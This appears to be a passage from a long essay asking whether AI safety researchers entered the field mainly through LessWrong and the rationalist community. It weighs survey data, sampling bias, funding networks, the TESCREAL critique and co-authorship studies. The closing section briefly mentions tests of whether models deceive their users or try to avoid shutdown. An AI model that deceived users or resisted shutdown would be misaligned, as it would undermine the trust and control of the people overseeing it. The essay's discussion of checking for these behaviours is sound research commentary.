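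LessWrong became less prominent in the later surveys. In 2019, 2,137 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. The most common answer was personal contacts, at 14%, while LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours were each named by 9.6%. Rethink Priorities, the research nonprofit that runs these surveys, reported in *EA Survey 2020* that personal contacts had risen to 16.3% and 80,000 Hours to 12.8%. Among people who got involved during 2020, podcasts had reached 15.2%. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% named personal contacts, 13.5% named 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% named books, articles and blog posts. LessWrong and Alexander's blogs had both become less common as a first source.

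The routes also differed by gender. In 2022, 18.4% of men had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, compared with 30.2% of women and people who chose neither "man" nor "woman". In LessWrong's 2014 survey, 87% of respondents were male. A history of recruitment focused mainly on forums will therefore probably leave out a larger share of the women than of the men.

People often first heard of effective altruism from one source and were drawn in by another. In 2020, 50.7% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, about four times the share who had first heard of effective altruism there. By 2022 the figure was 58.0%, and 44.0% named personal contact with effective altruists. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

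Neither question establishes what would have happened without the source. A student might read the Harry Potter novel at 16, forget about it, and at 21 have a friend who persuades her to apply for a research job. She will name the novel if a survey asks where she first heard of the ideas, and probably the friend if it asks what mattered most. But she might have taken the job without reading the novel, and another friend might have told her about the job a year later. Where people first heard of the ideas shows only the order of events, whereas calling a source a pipeline is a causal claim that they would not have come without it.

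The mistake can also make LessWrong look less important than it was. Someone may hear about AI risk from a lecturer, do nothing for years, and change career only after reading the Sequences. If the friend in the example had learned of the field on LessWrong, the site would have recruited the student indirectly, but the survey would record only a personal contact. Some of the growth in personal contacts may therefore be a delayed effect of older blogs and books.

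A more basic limit of these figures as evidence about AI safety is that many effective altruists work on something else. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2020 what had most helped people to have a positive impact, 32.1% chose GiveWell, whose recommendations mostly concern health and poverty.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy surveyed a group much closer to AI safety. They wanted to know which movement-building efforts had worked so they could decide what to fund. Between September and November 2020 they invited 242 people, and 217 replied. They offered each respondent $200 to fill in a form that probably took about three hours.

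Advisers had recommended most of the respondents as likely to do a great deal of good through work on the long-term future. Most had come to the advisers' attention since 2017. Rose (2021) explains in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that some worked on AI and others on government policy, general research or growing the movement, and that many were young people who had not yet settled on a career. The published results combine all of these groups.

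Rose could work out where most respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, including rationalism and Bostrom's work on existential risk. About a quarter had learned of these ideas mainly through a friend, partner or relative, and no individual had introduced more than two respondents. LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel were somewhat more common sources than in the EA Survey. The median respondent was 20 at that first encounter, and the median year was 2015.

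Rose and Zabel also asked, in four different ways, what had most increased each person's expected positive impact on the world. In response to open-ended questions, people named 867 factors, including supportive families and their own open-mindedness. A little under half of these factors were clearly connected to effective altruism or related communities. In other questions, people rated 34 specific organisations, writings and meeting places. "Helped a lot" counted as 10 points, "helped" as 3 and "slightly helped" as 1, with negative points for influences that had got in the way.

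Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* puts the influences that did well on most of these measures in a top group: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. It puts LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI in a second group because they did well on some measures and worse on others.

LessWrong's lower position is a little misleading. Rose and Zabel asked respondents to count the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing separately from the site, so someone whose life changed after reading the Sequences on LessWrong would have raised Yudkowsky's score but perhaps not LessWrong's. For this history, the two are best counted together.

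Rose compared types of influence using people's own lists of the most important factors. Organisations received about 40% of the credit, direct contact with particular people 30%, writings such as books and blogs 15%, and groups and forums 10%. These figures depend on what people remembered. CFAR ranked fourth on the unweighted version of this measure, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents had listed it, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

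The answers also depended on how Rose and Zabel asked. Local groups came first or tied for first when respondents could answer freely, but fourth or seventh when respondents used the list of 34. Rose checked the answers of 50 respondents and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves, naming one organisation or book among the most important things in their lives and then choosing a different one as the most important on the list.

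No item on the list received more than 10% of the points. The best scored only about 40 times as high as the worst, though Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over 100 times as influential as the others. This is the strongest survey evidence against a single source, but it doesn't exclude a single kind of source. Rose classed ten of the 34 influences as rationalist or close to it but did not publish their combined score, which could be large even if each individual score was modest. Respondents were more likely to feel negative about the rationalist influences than about the others.

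A more serious limitation of the sample is that Rose and Zabel mostly invited people who already knew effective altruism and related ideas, or who knew somebody in those circles. The survey cannot be used to estimate what share of AI safety researchers came through effective altruism, because it left out nearly everyone who didn't. It also left out people who had considered this kind of work and decided against it. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked for organisations on the list.

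A shared background isn't necessarily a cause. Of the respondents, 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities, a much larger share than any website or institute could be credited with recruiting, but that doesn't mean universities such as Oxford and Stanford led them all into AI safety. People sometimes make this mistake about LessWrong, concluding that it brought researchers into the field because most of them have read it.

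CFAR's count from the end of 2019 found that 58% of the technical researchers at five organisations had attended one of its workshops, but CFAR estimated that the workshops had really affected the careers of at least 23%. In Rose's survey, 13 of the 217 respondents mentioned discovering two communities independently, such as LessWrong and GiveWell. Nobody had asked them about this, so the true number is probably higher. These people might well have arrived even if they had found only one of the two.

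### Surveys of researchers, and who answers them

Surveying researchers directly would solve some of these problems, but the survey organisers have to find them first. The easiest way is to post a link on LessWrong and the EA Forum, but people who read those forums are then much more likely to see it.

Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 30% read LessWrong. A survey spreads through the forum, and 40% of the readers reply but only 10% of the others do. That makes 120 replies from readers and 70 from everybody else, so the share of readers among the replies is

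$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 63\%.$$

An honest report of the results would show readers making up nearly two-thirds of the field, when they make up less than one-third. The calculation has the same form as the taxi problem.

A larger survey would have the same error. With 10,000 researchers and the same response rates, there would be 1,900 replies, and 63% would still come from readers. Correcting the error requires knowing how much more likely readers were to reply. If 63% of replies come from readers, then readers make up 30% of the field if they were four times as likely to reply (as in the example), 46% if they were twice as likely, and 15% if they were ten times as likely. Organisers hardly ever know this ratio, because they don't know how many people saw the link and ignored it.

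Survey counts are safer to rely on than percentages. If 70 researchers say they came through LessWrong, and they remember correctly, then at least 70 did, even if the sample is unrepresentative. The count doesn't show what share of researchers came through LessWrong, because that also depends on how many other researchers there are.

The bias needn't always favour the most committed people. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published in 2024, reports on samples of effective altruists and alignment researchers. One person who had started the survey found it long, and guessed that it would mostly attract people who were less involved and put a lower value on their time. The organisers replied that it took about 15 minutes and earned a $40 donation to charity, and that the answers came from a good range of organisations. The discussion of the results covers people's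 beliefs, including the finding that effective altruists were more lukewarm about longtermism than they expected their fellow members to be. It doesn't give a figure for how alignment researchers entered the field.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, made almost no use of the forums and found most of their 93 respondents through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They found others through social media and by looking up researchers who had written influential papers. The sample includes people who work on AI ethics as well as safety: 32 did technical research, 26 studied AI's effects on society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical or philosophical questions.

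This method has its own bias, because 70.9% of respondents worked in universities. The sample will therefore contain too few people from safety teams at AI companies, which employ many of the people the pipeline claim is about. Respondents had an average of 4.4 years' experience in the field, so a typical respondent started around 2021 or 2022, long after LessWrong's early growth. But Bo and colleagues were studying why AI researchers so rarely run experiments or interviews with people, and they did not report how respondents entered the field. Comparing how this group and a group recruited on LessWrong say they entered the field would give a rough idea of how much recruiting through forums distorts the answers.

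Figures from training programmes don't show where the field's staff came from, even for recent years. MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety for a much larger number of people. Both mainly report how many people they train and what those people do afterwards, which is useful for judging the programmes. Even a full list of how applicants had heard of MATS would mostly show where MATS advertises, because people who apply for a fellowship in AI safety are usually already interested in the subject. It would also leave out researchers who went straight from a doctorate to a company.

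### What share each source can support

The evidence is best for the middle of the period and worst for the present:

| Period | Evidence | Largest share it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2014 | LessWrong's surveys | 22% to 26% of respondents came through the novel; nothing about AI safety staff |
| 2015 to 2018 | Rose | No single influence had over 10% of the points, among people in or near effective altruism |
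| Up to 2019 | CFAR's count | 58% of 66 technical researchers had attended a workshop; workshops mattered to at least 23% |
| 2019 to 2022 | EA Surveys | LessWrong was the first source for about 10% of effective altruists in 2019, and became less common |
| 2023 to 2026 | LessWrong's survey for 2024 | 13% of respondents had found a job or an employee through the community |

Percentages matter less for the years up to 2014, because the field was small enough to list. In 2014, Yudkowsky counted four people working full-time on making AI friendly, all of them at MIRI or FHI. On his narrow definition, the early field came almost entirely from one small network. A broader definition that included Stuart Russell and Shane Legg would lower the share, but no survey measures by how much.

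CFAR's count is the best evidence for the late 2010s because it started from the researchers rather than from a forum. It shows that most technical safety researchers at those five organisations had been in contact with the rationalists, but not that most came because of them. The 23% is CFAR's judgment of its own influence and covers only workshops, so the share for LessWrong, the Sequences and the workshops together could be considerably higher.

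There is no usable figure for the field as a whole since 2022. This matters because AI safety has grown a great deal since then, and Hinton, Bengio and ChatGPT have made the subject familiar to people who have never heard of LessWrong. Data are scarcest for companies' safety teams, government institutes, and researchers outside North America and Europe, who made up less than a tenth of the 2026 survey sample.

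Filling this gap would not be especially difficult. Someone would have to compile staff lists from the main AI safety organisations, choose names at random, and keep contacting the people who didn't reply. They would need to ask where each person first heard of the subject, what changed their plans, and what they would probably be doing otherwise. CFAR worked from a list like this in 2019, but it counted only the effect of its own workshops.

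## The dispute over a single pipeline, 2023 to 2026

Because no survey shows how people have entered AI safety since 2022, writers who disagree about the pipeline have relied on other evidence, including grants, publications, friendships and the history of ideas. In *Rationalists*, Kleske (2026) stated the claim for a single source in its strongest form, writing that the people building the most powerful AI systems "share an origin story", that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all trace their ideas to the rationalists, and that CFAR's workshops supplied these companies with staff.

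Some of his history is wrong. SL4 began in 2000, not 2001, and Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences for Overcoming Bias, because LessWrong didn't exist until 2009. The claim about DeepMind doesn't fit Hassabis, who was planning his career in AI before there was a rationalist movement. But a better case for a single pipeline depends less on where people started than on what they read, how they work and who pays them.

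### Ahmed's study of a community

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, began the most detailed research on this with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens:

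1. Career advice and web forums bring people in and give them somewhere to discuss ideas.
2. Forecasts put numbers on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
3. Research papers turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems.
4. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions that the community cares about.

Ahmed and colleagues introduce their paper with an invented computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company because of what she read on a forum, and then uses research from the same forum at work. In an interview with Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that much of the research on the forums has not been peer reviewed, and that people build on one another's posts very quickly because they think the problem is urgent. She also said that the community had its own think tanks and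 pollsters, whose figures on how many people expect AI to kill everyone then reached journalists and politicians.

The recruits had mostly studied computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. According to Ahmed, they read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's books on effective altruism and the future, and Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about existential risk. None of these is about the psychology of judgment. If this list is typical, someone could go through the pipeline without reading Kahneman and Tversky.

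The study is good evidence that such a community exists and that its parts support one another. It is weaker evidence about AI safety as a whole, because the researchers started by looking at who had received money from the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX set up in 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future. A fund run by effective altruists will have supported many effective altruists, so this starting point has the same weakness as Open Philanthropy's survey of people its advisers already knew. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, so they could describe the network in detail without finding out how many people worked on AI safety outside it.

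Ahmed is also a critic of the community. She called the public release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and said that many researchers consider the work on extinction pseudoscientific. Her description of the institutions can be accurate whatever her opinion of the ideas, and LessWrong's members would probably recognise most of it.

### Shared funders

The evidence about funding supports the pipeline claim better than the evidence about what people read does. Open Philanthropy gave grants to MIRI, FHI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, Redwood Research, OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Jaan Tallinn supported several of the same organisations and led Anthropic's first investment round. According to Ahmed, the community was not very big in 2022 but was very well funded by a few philanthropies and individual billionaires. She also mentioned a research fund of about $20 million that such donors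 had helped create at the US government's National Science Foundation.

Concentrated funding can join people with different origins into a single network. Russell was worried about AI before he met anyone from MIRI, but once the same foundation funded both his centre and MIRI, students at both could meet at the same events and apply for the same fellowships. Funders also influence which questions seem worth asking, because young researchers notice which projects get grants. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and so lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults.

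The collapse of FTX in November 2022 showed that the network did not depend on any one donor. FTX's Future Fund closed within a year of opening, and Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also pay their own safety researchers, so the evidence about shared donors applies mainly to nonprofits and a few university centres.

### The TESCREAL argument

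Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the community further back than LessWrong. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher who used to write about existential risk from inside the movement. Together they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

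| Ideology | Main idea | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to go beyond human limits | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, free-market form of transhumanism | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Greater-than-human intelligence is coming and could be wonderful | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Merge with machines and spread through space | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel |
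| Rationalism | Improve human reasoning | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence to do the most good | Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Give great weight to the far future | William MacAskill |

They published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* gives a short version. It has roughly six steps:

1. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, although nothing about computer science required them to choose this goal.
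2. The people who made it a goal, and many who paid for it, came from these seven movements.
3. The movements share a habit of ranking minds by intelligence and a hope that superior beings will create a utopia.
4. These values come from the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America, mainly through transhumanism.
5. Pursuing this goal therefore repeats some of the harms of eugenics. It benefits a small elite, and talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.
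6. Engineers should give up on general intelligence and build systems for particular purposes, which they can test properly.

The second step is largely right about the movement's early history. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky had all argued on the extropians' list before any of them wrote for Overcoming Bias. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres uses this shared past to explain why some people from the same circles want to build powerful AI quickly and others fear it will kill everybody. The article gives both sides "common origins", and DeepMind's meeting with Peter Thiel at the Singularity Institute's conference is a good example. The second step is much less convincing about the many engineers who came from ordinary machine learning. Because the 2024 paper is about the ideas behind the race, Globaia, a site that summarises it, adds that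 many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. With that qualification, a great many counterexamples among the staff wouldn't refute the argument, but the argument also can't be evidence of where the staff came from.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he thought other changes would come long before this could matter. *Superintelligence* discusses choosing embryos for intelligence, which Ahmed called a eugenicist thought experiment. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email about intelligence he had sent to the extropians' list in the 1990s.

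This is evidence that some prominent transhumanists were interested in heredity and intelligence, but not that they took their reasons for building or fearing AI from eugenics. Transhumanists usually reply that eugenicists wanted the state to decide who had children, while transhumanists want people to make their own choices about their bodies and families. Gebru and Torres answer that a society can do a lot of harm by ranking people even if it doesn't coerce anyone. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what was wrong with eugenics, and research into Huxley's friendships won't resolve that.

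Some people covered by the acronym have replied. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that Gebru and Torres ignored the movement's left-wing tradition and treated loosely connected people as if they shared a plan. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, called the bundle a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and asked whether the label is informative. Yudkowsky's change of mind is a good reason to ask. In 1999 he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and by 2003 he thought that doing so carelessly would kill everyone. He was a transhumanist and a singularitarian both times, so the label doesn't predict which policy he would support. He still expected a wonderful future if somebody solved the safety problem, as Gebru and Torres could answer, but the difference between building a machine now and stopping until it is safe matters a great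 deal to everybody else.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cited the eugenics argument as background, but based their predictions about published research on the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all humanity. They therefore expected researchers to treat racial harm as a matter of bias rather than safety. They had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This shows that safety researchers at these conferences hardly ever present racial harm as part of their subject, but it is weak evidence about why. The classification put most research on social bias under ethics, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge, though they also checked the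 wording of abstracts and where papers on race appeared. An ordinary division of labour between two fields would produce much the same pattern, whether or not one of them had any connection with eugenics.

On this argument, LessWrong descends from the transhumanists rather than from Kahneman and Tversky, and the psychology of judgment played a minor role. The personal ties among Overcoming Bias's first writers support this, but what they read about error came from the psychologists. The extropians' link to LessWrong is also far better documented than their link to the Eugenics Society of thirty years earlier, which consists mainly of a shared word and some shared themes.

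### Roots in engineering and machine learning

People worried about controlling intelligent machines long before the extropians and their transhumanist mailing list. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that domination by machines comes nearer as they become more capable. However, Wiener did not create a field of research on the problem.

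In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what AI safety researchers study. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They read these and kept the 383 relevant ones, published up to November 2023.

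The 383 papers fell into four groups. The first was about people and society, including trust and accountability. The second was about how a system that learns by trial and error can avoid dangerous actions while it learns. The third was about the reliability of programs that classify things, and the fourth was about deliberate attacks on those programs. The most common risk was noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred photograph that makes an otherwise accurate program fail. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared this research to older work on aircraft, medicines, control systems and computer security, and concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering.

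Their review shows that many people work on making AI safe without mentioning extinction. It can't show how much of the field came from LessWrong, because it left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, which is where the rationalists' organisations published much of their work. The search terms also brought in research on "robust" classifiers by people who may never have considered their work AI safety.

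The older *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some of these roots became part of AI safety only later. It describes three separate areas of research: AI safety, fairness in machine learning, and autonomous machines that work with people. In their account, the third area inherited control theory and aerospace's habit of checking that systems are safe. They called AI safety "nascent", said it had no independent conference, and gave extinction as the risk that distinguished it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could reasonably argue that the field should include all this engineering, but that doesn't mean the people who founded AI safety organisations learned from it.

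Whether the single-pipeline claim is true depends largely on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition, under which any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. They argue that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. By that definition the claim is false, because thousands of engineers and social scientists with no contact with rationalists are doing AI safety. If AI safety means preventing machines from escaping human control, the claim is close to true for 2014 and uncertain today.

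Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, produced a very different collection when they added papers from the safety organisations themselves. The added papers came from individual researchers and some 35 groups, including MIRI, FHI, Redwood and METR, but also Meta, Tsinghua University and a robotics laboratory. These sources supplied 1,397 of the new collection's 1,780 safety papers, or 78%. Safety researchers in this larger sample mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems, whereas AI ethics researchers had spent longer on injustice and harms that were already happening. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance.

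A method can also come from outside the group that uses it. The Edinburgh Futures Institute points out that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, came from cybersecurity. Even if a company's red team consisted entirely of former LessWrong readers, its method would still have come from people who had spent decades protecting computer networks.

### Who writes papers with whom

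If AI safety grew out of one closed community, its researchers should mostly work with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested whether safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. In the resulting network of co-authors, 83.1% of the connections were within safety or within ethics.

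They also counted the steps from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of such pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors. So the two groups are further apart than chance would make them, though the difference is modest.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields, compared with 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. They took the 58% as a sign that contact depends on a few people, but most academic networks have a few very well-connected members, and here those members would have linked almost any two groups.

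There are other reasons not to treat the 83.1% as evidence of a single pipeline. Just over half of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also left out everyone with only one paper, which removed 78% of the authors and probably most of the newcomers. Above all, a gap between safety and ethics doesn't show that the safety researchers had a common origin. A specialist in attacks on image classifiers may never have written a paper with a specialist in fair hiring or visited LessWrong. Testing the pipeline claim would require looking for separate groups within AI safety and checking whether one contains the people from MIRI, FHI and the early workshops.

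### Government institutes and universities after 2022

Silva and Oduro counted the safety papers accepted at ten conferences and found 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. CFAR's and MIRI's workshops could not have trained enough people to write this many. The subjects had also moved away from the older network's main fears. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons or controlling AI systems that might resist. More than a third were about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. The shift in subjects is weaker evidence of new origins than it looks, because organisations that study catastrophes often publish on their own websites, and because Chris Olah, a friend of Karnofsky's and a founder of Anthropic, did much to make interpretability popular.

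A growing field can dilute an older network and still give it more influence. Suppose that 60 of a field's first 100 people came from one community. The field then hires 900 more, of whom only 10% have the same background. The community's share falls from 60% to

$$\frac{60 + 90}{1{,}000} = 15\%,$$

but its members have increased from 60 to 150, and the original 60 are now senior enough to run things.

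Britain set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. The older network around FHI and MIRI seems to have supplied some of the most important people at both, while other employees came from the civil service, companies and universities. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at FHI, became the British institute's chief technology officer. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's early workshops, became head of AI safety at the American one.

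But governments also set priorities of their own. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and national security. The Americans dropped "safety" from their institute's name that June. By then governments, rather than philanthropists, were paying the staff and could change what they worked on. *A global capital for AI safety is emerging*, a 2026 article in Nature, describes Britain as gaining influence through its growing AI safety ecosystem, far from the rationalists' base in California.

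The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is another example of this mixture. Bengio led it, with organising staff from the British institute and from Mila, his research institute in Montreal. The 19 civil society organisations that reviewed it included the Royal Society, the Mozilla Foundation, groups from Israel, New Zealand and Turkey, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had begun as a team at FHI. The Centre's inclusion could be cited as evidence that the old network was still present, but it was only one of the 19.

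The student groups were closer to the older network. Ahmed described students forming campus groups and asking their universities for courses on alignment, and Open Philanthropy paid some of the organisers. Their growth probably owed a lot to effective altruism, at least at first. University research has more mixed origins. Bo and colleagues trace AI safety partly to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and partly to much older safety engineering, and say that complaints about a narrow in-group led the field to include more work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

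The growth after 2022 therefore reduced the network's share of researchers, but people and funders from the network kept a good deal of influence over institutes, student groups and company policy.

### The argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up shares he would have received two months later, and that his post was viewed more than a hundred million times within a day. Evan Hubinger, who had come to Anthropic from MIRI, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. Elon Musk called the affair a psychological operation.

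Duncan, a software engineer, wrote a long attack on the rationalists and called the Harry Potter novel a "recruiting pipeline". The surveys support this for LessWrong's readers but not for AI safety staff. Some of his other claims are more careful, such as that the people he described "are not a secret society" but a social scene in which friends and partners often work for organisations that fund or advise one another. Karnofsky disclosed in 2017 that he lived with Dario Amodei while his foundation gave money to OpenAI, which fits this description well.

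Josh Marshall responded to the same events on 17 September in *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, published by Talking Points Memo, the American political news site he founded. He wrote, based on a *Wall Street Journal* profile, that Coxon had spent his formative years among London's rationalists. Marshall considered popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism a mixture of absurd ideas, and said it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI came from that world. But he warned readers not to conclude from this that AI is fine.

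Coxon is a poor example of recruitment into AI safety, because his job was to make models more capable. His career does fit the broader claim that rationalists have supplied the AI companies with staff. But journalists looked into his past because he had become famous for a warning, so we can't infer from his case how common such a past is among his colleagues.

Venkatesh Rao, a writer who has had rationalist friends and readers for nearly twenty years, used "the EA formation" in *EA Safety* (2026) to mean the whole network of philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He thought most of its aims were good, but objected that its members are skilled at expressing uncertainty within a model, for example by saying 60% instead of 80%, and bad at doubting the model itself. They may therefore fail to notice when people from another culture or with another kind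 of expertise see something their numbers can't represent. He considered this dangerous because the same people feel a strong duty to act on their conclusions.

The forecasting tournaments provide some support for Rao. When researchers asked superforecasters directly about transformative AI, they gave it a far lower chance than their own figures implied when entered into Cotra's model, so the choice of model mattered much more than a few percentage points of calibration. But people in this network have often written about that problem, which counts against Rao. Examples include Ord and Sandberg's 2010 paper on faulty safety arguments and Karnofsky's writing on his distrust of calculations with huge stakes. Rao could answer that Ord and Karnofsky treated even this doubt as something to calculate.

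His definition also makes his claim about the network's size hard to test. He includes anybody whose thinking has been shaped by the network's ideas and methods, whether or not they consider themselves members. By that standard, a professor who reads Bostrom and becomes worried has joined the network, so the argument about AI risk can almost never spread beyond it.

### Why a shared origin would not settle the question

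Even if Kleske is right and everyone who fears AI learned to do so from LessWrong, that would not make them wrong. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and all three were eugenicists. Their views are a good reason to scrutinise what they said about race and heredity, but they don't make a correlation coefficient calculated today any less accurate. Similarly, a very capable machine with the wrong goal could be dangerous even if Gebru and Torres are right about every ancestor of the AI companies.

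Origins do matter when you have to take somebody's word for something. Most people can't evaluate the technical arguments about AI, so they look at who is worried. Let $D$ mean that the danger is serious and $W$ that a certain group warns about it. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}.$$

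Suppose you start with a 10% chance of serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. A community that selects its members for being worried might be 90% likely to warn you whether or not the danger is real. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the warning should leave your estimate at 10%. Now suppose a second group, without that history of selection, would be 60% likely to warn you if the danger were real and 15% likely if it weren't. Their warning multiplies the odds by 4 and raises your estimate to about 31%.

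Learning that all the warnings come from one community can therefore cancel the weight you gave them. It can't lower your estimate of the danger below the 10% you started with, unless you think that community is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. Marshall was right that a movement's absurdity doesn't show that AI is safe.

This is also why the pipeline matters to people who count experts. A hundred researchers who all learned the argument from the same essays provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached it separately. Hinton and Bengio had heard the arguments years before they accepted them, but their careers gave them reasons to resist, so their agreement probably counts for more than that of another LessWrong member. People who dismiss the danger can also share origins and interests. A company that sells AI, for example, has an obvious motive to reassure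 its customers. Coxon gave up his shares, which makes it less likely that he was warning people for money, but he could be sincere and mistaken.

Other researchers can check some safety claims without trusting anyone, for instance by testing whether a model deceives its users or tries to avoid shutdown, but so far they may not be doing this often enough. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, searched ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to find faults in the main result, and found none. The sample was tiny and one person classified all the papers, but allowing for chance, the true share of papers that mention such a check is probably below 28%.
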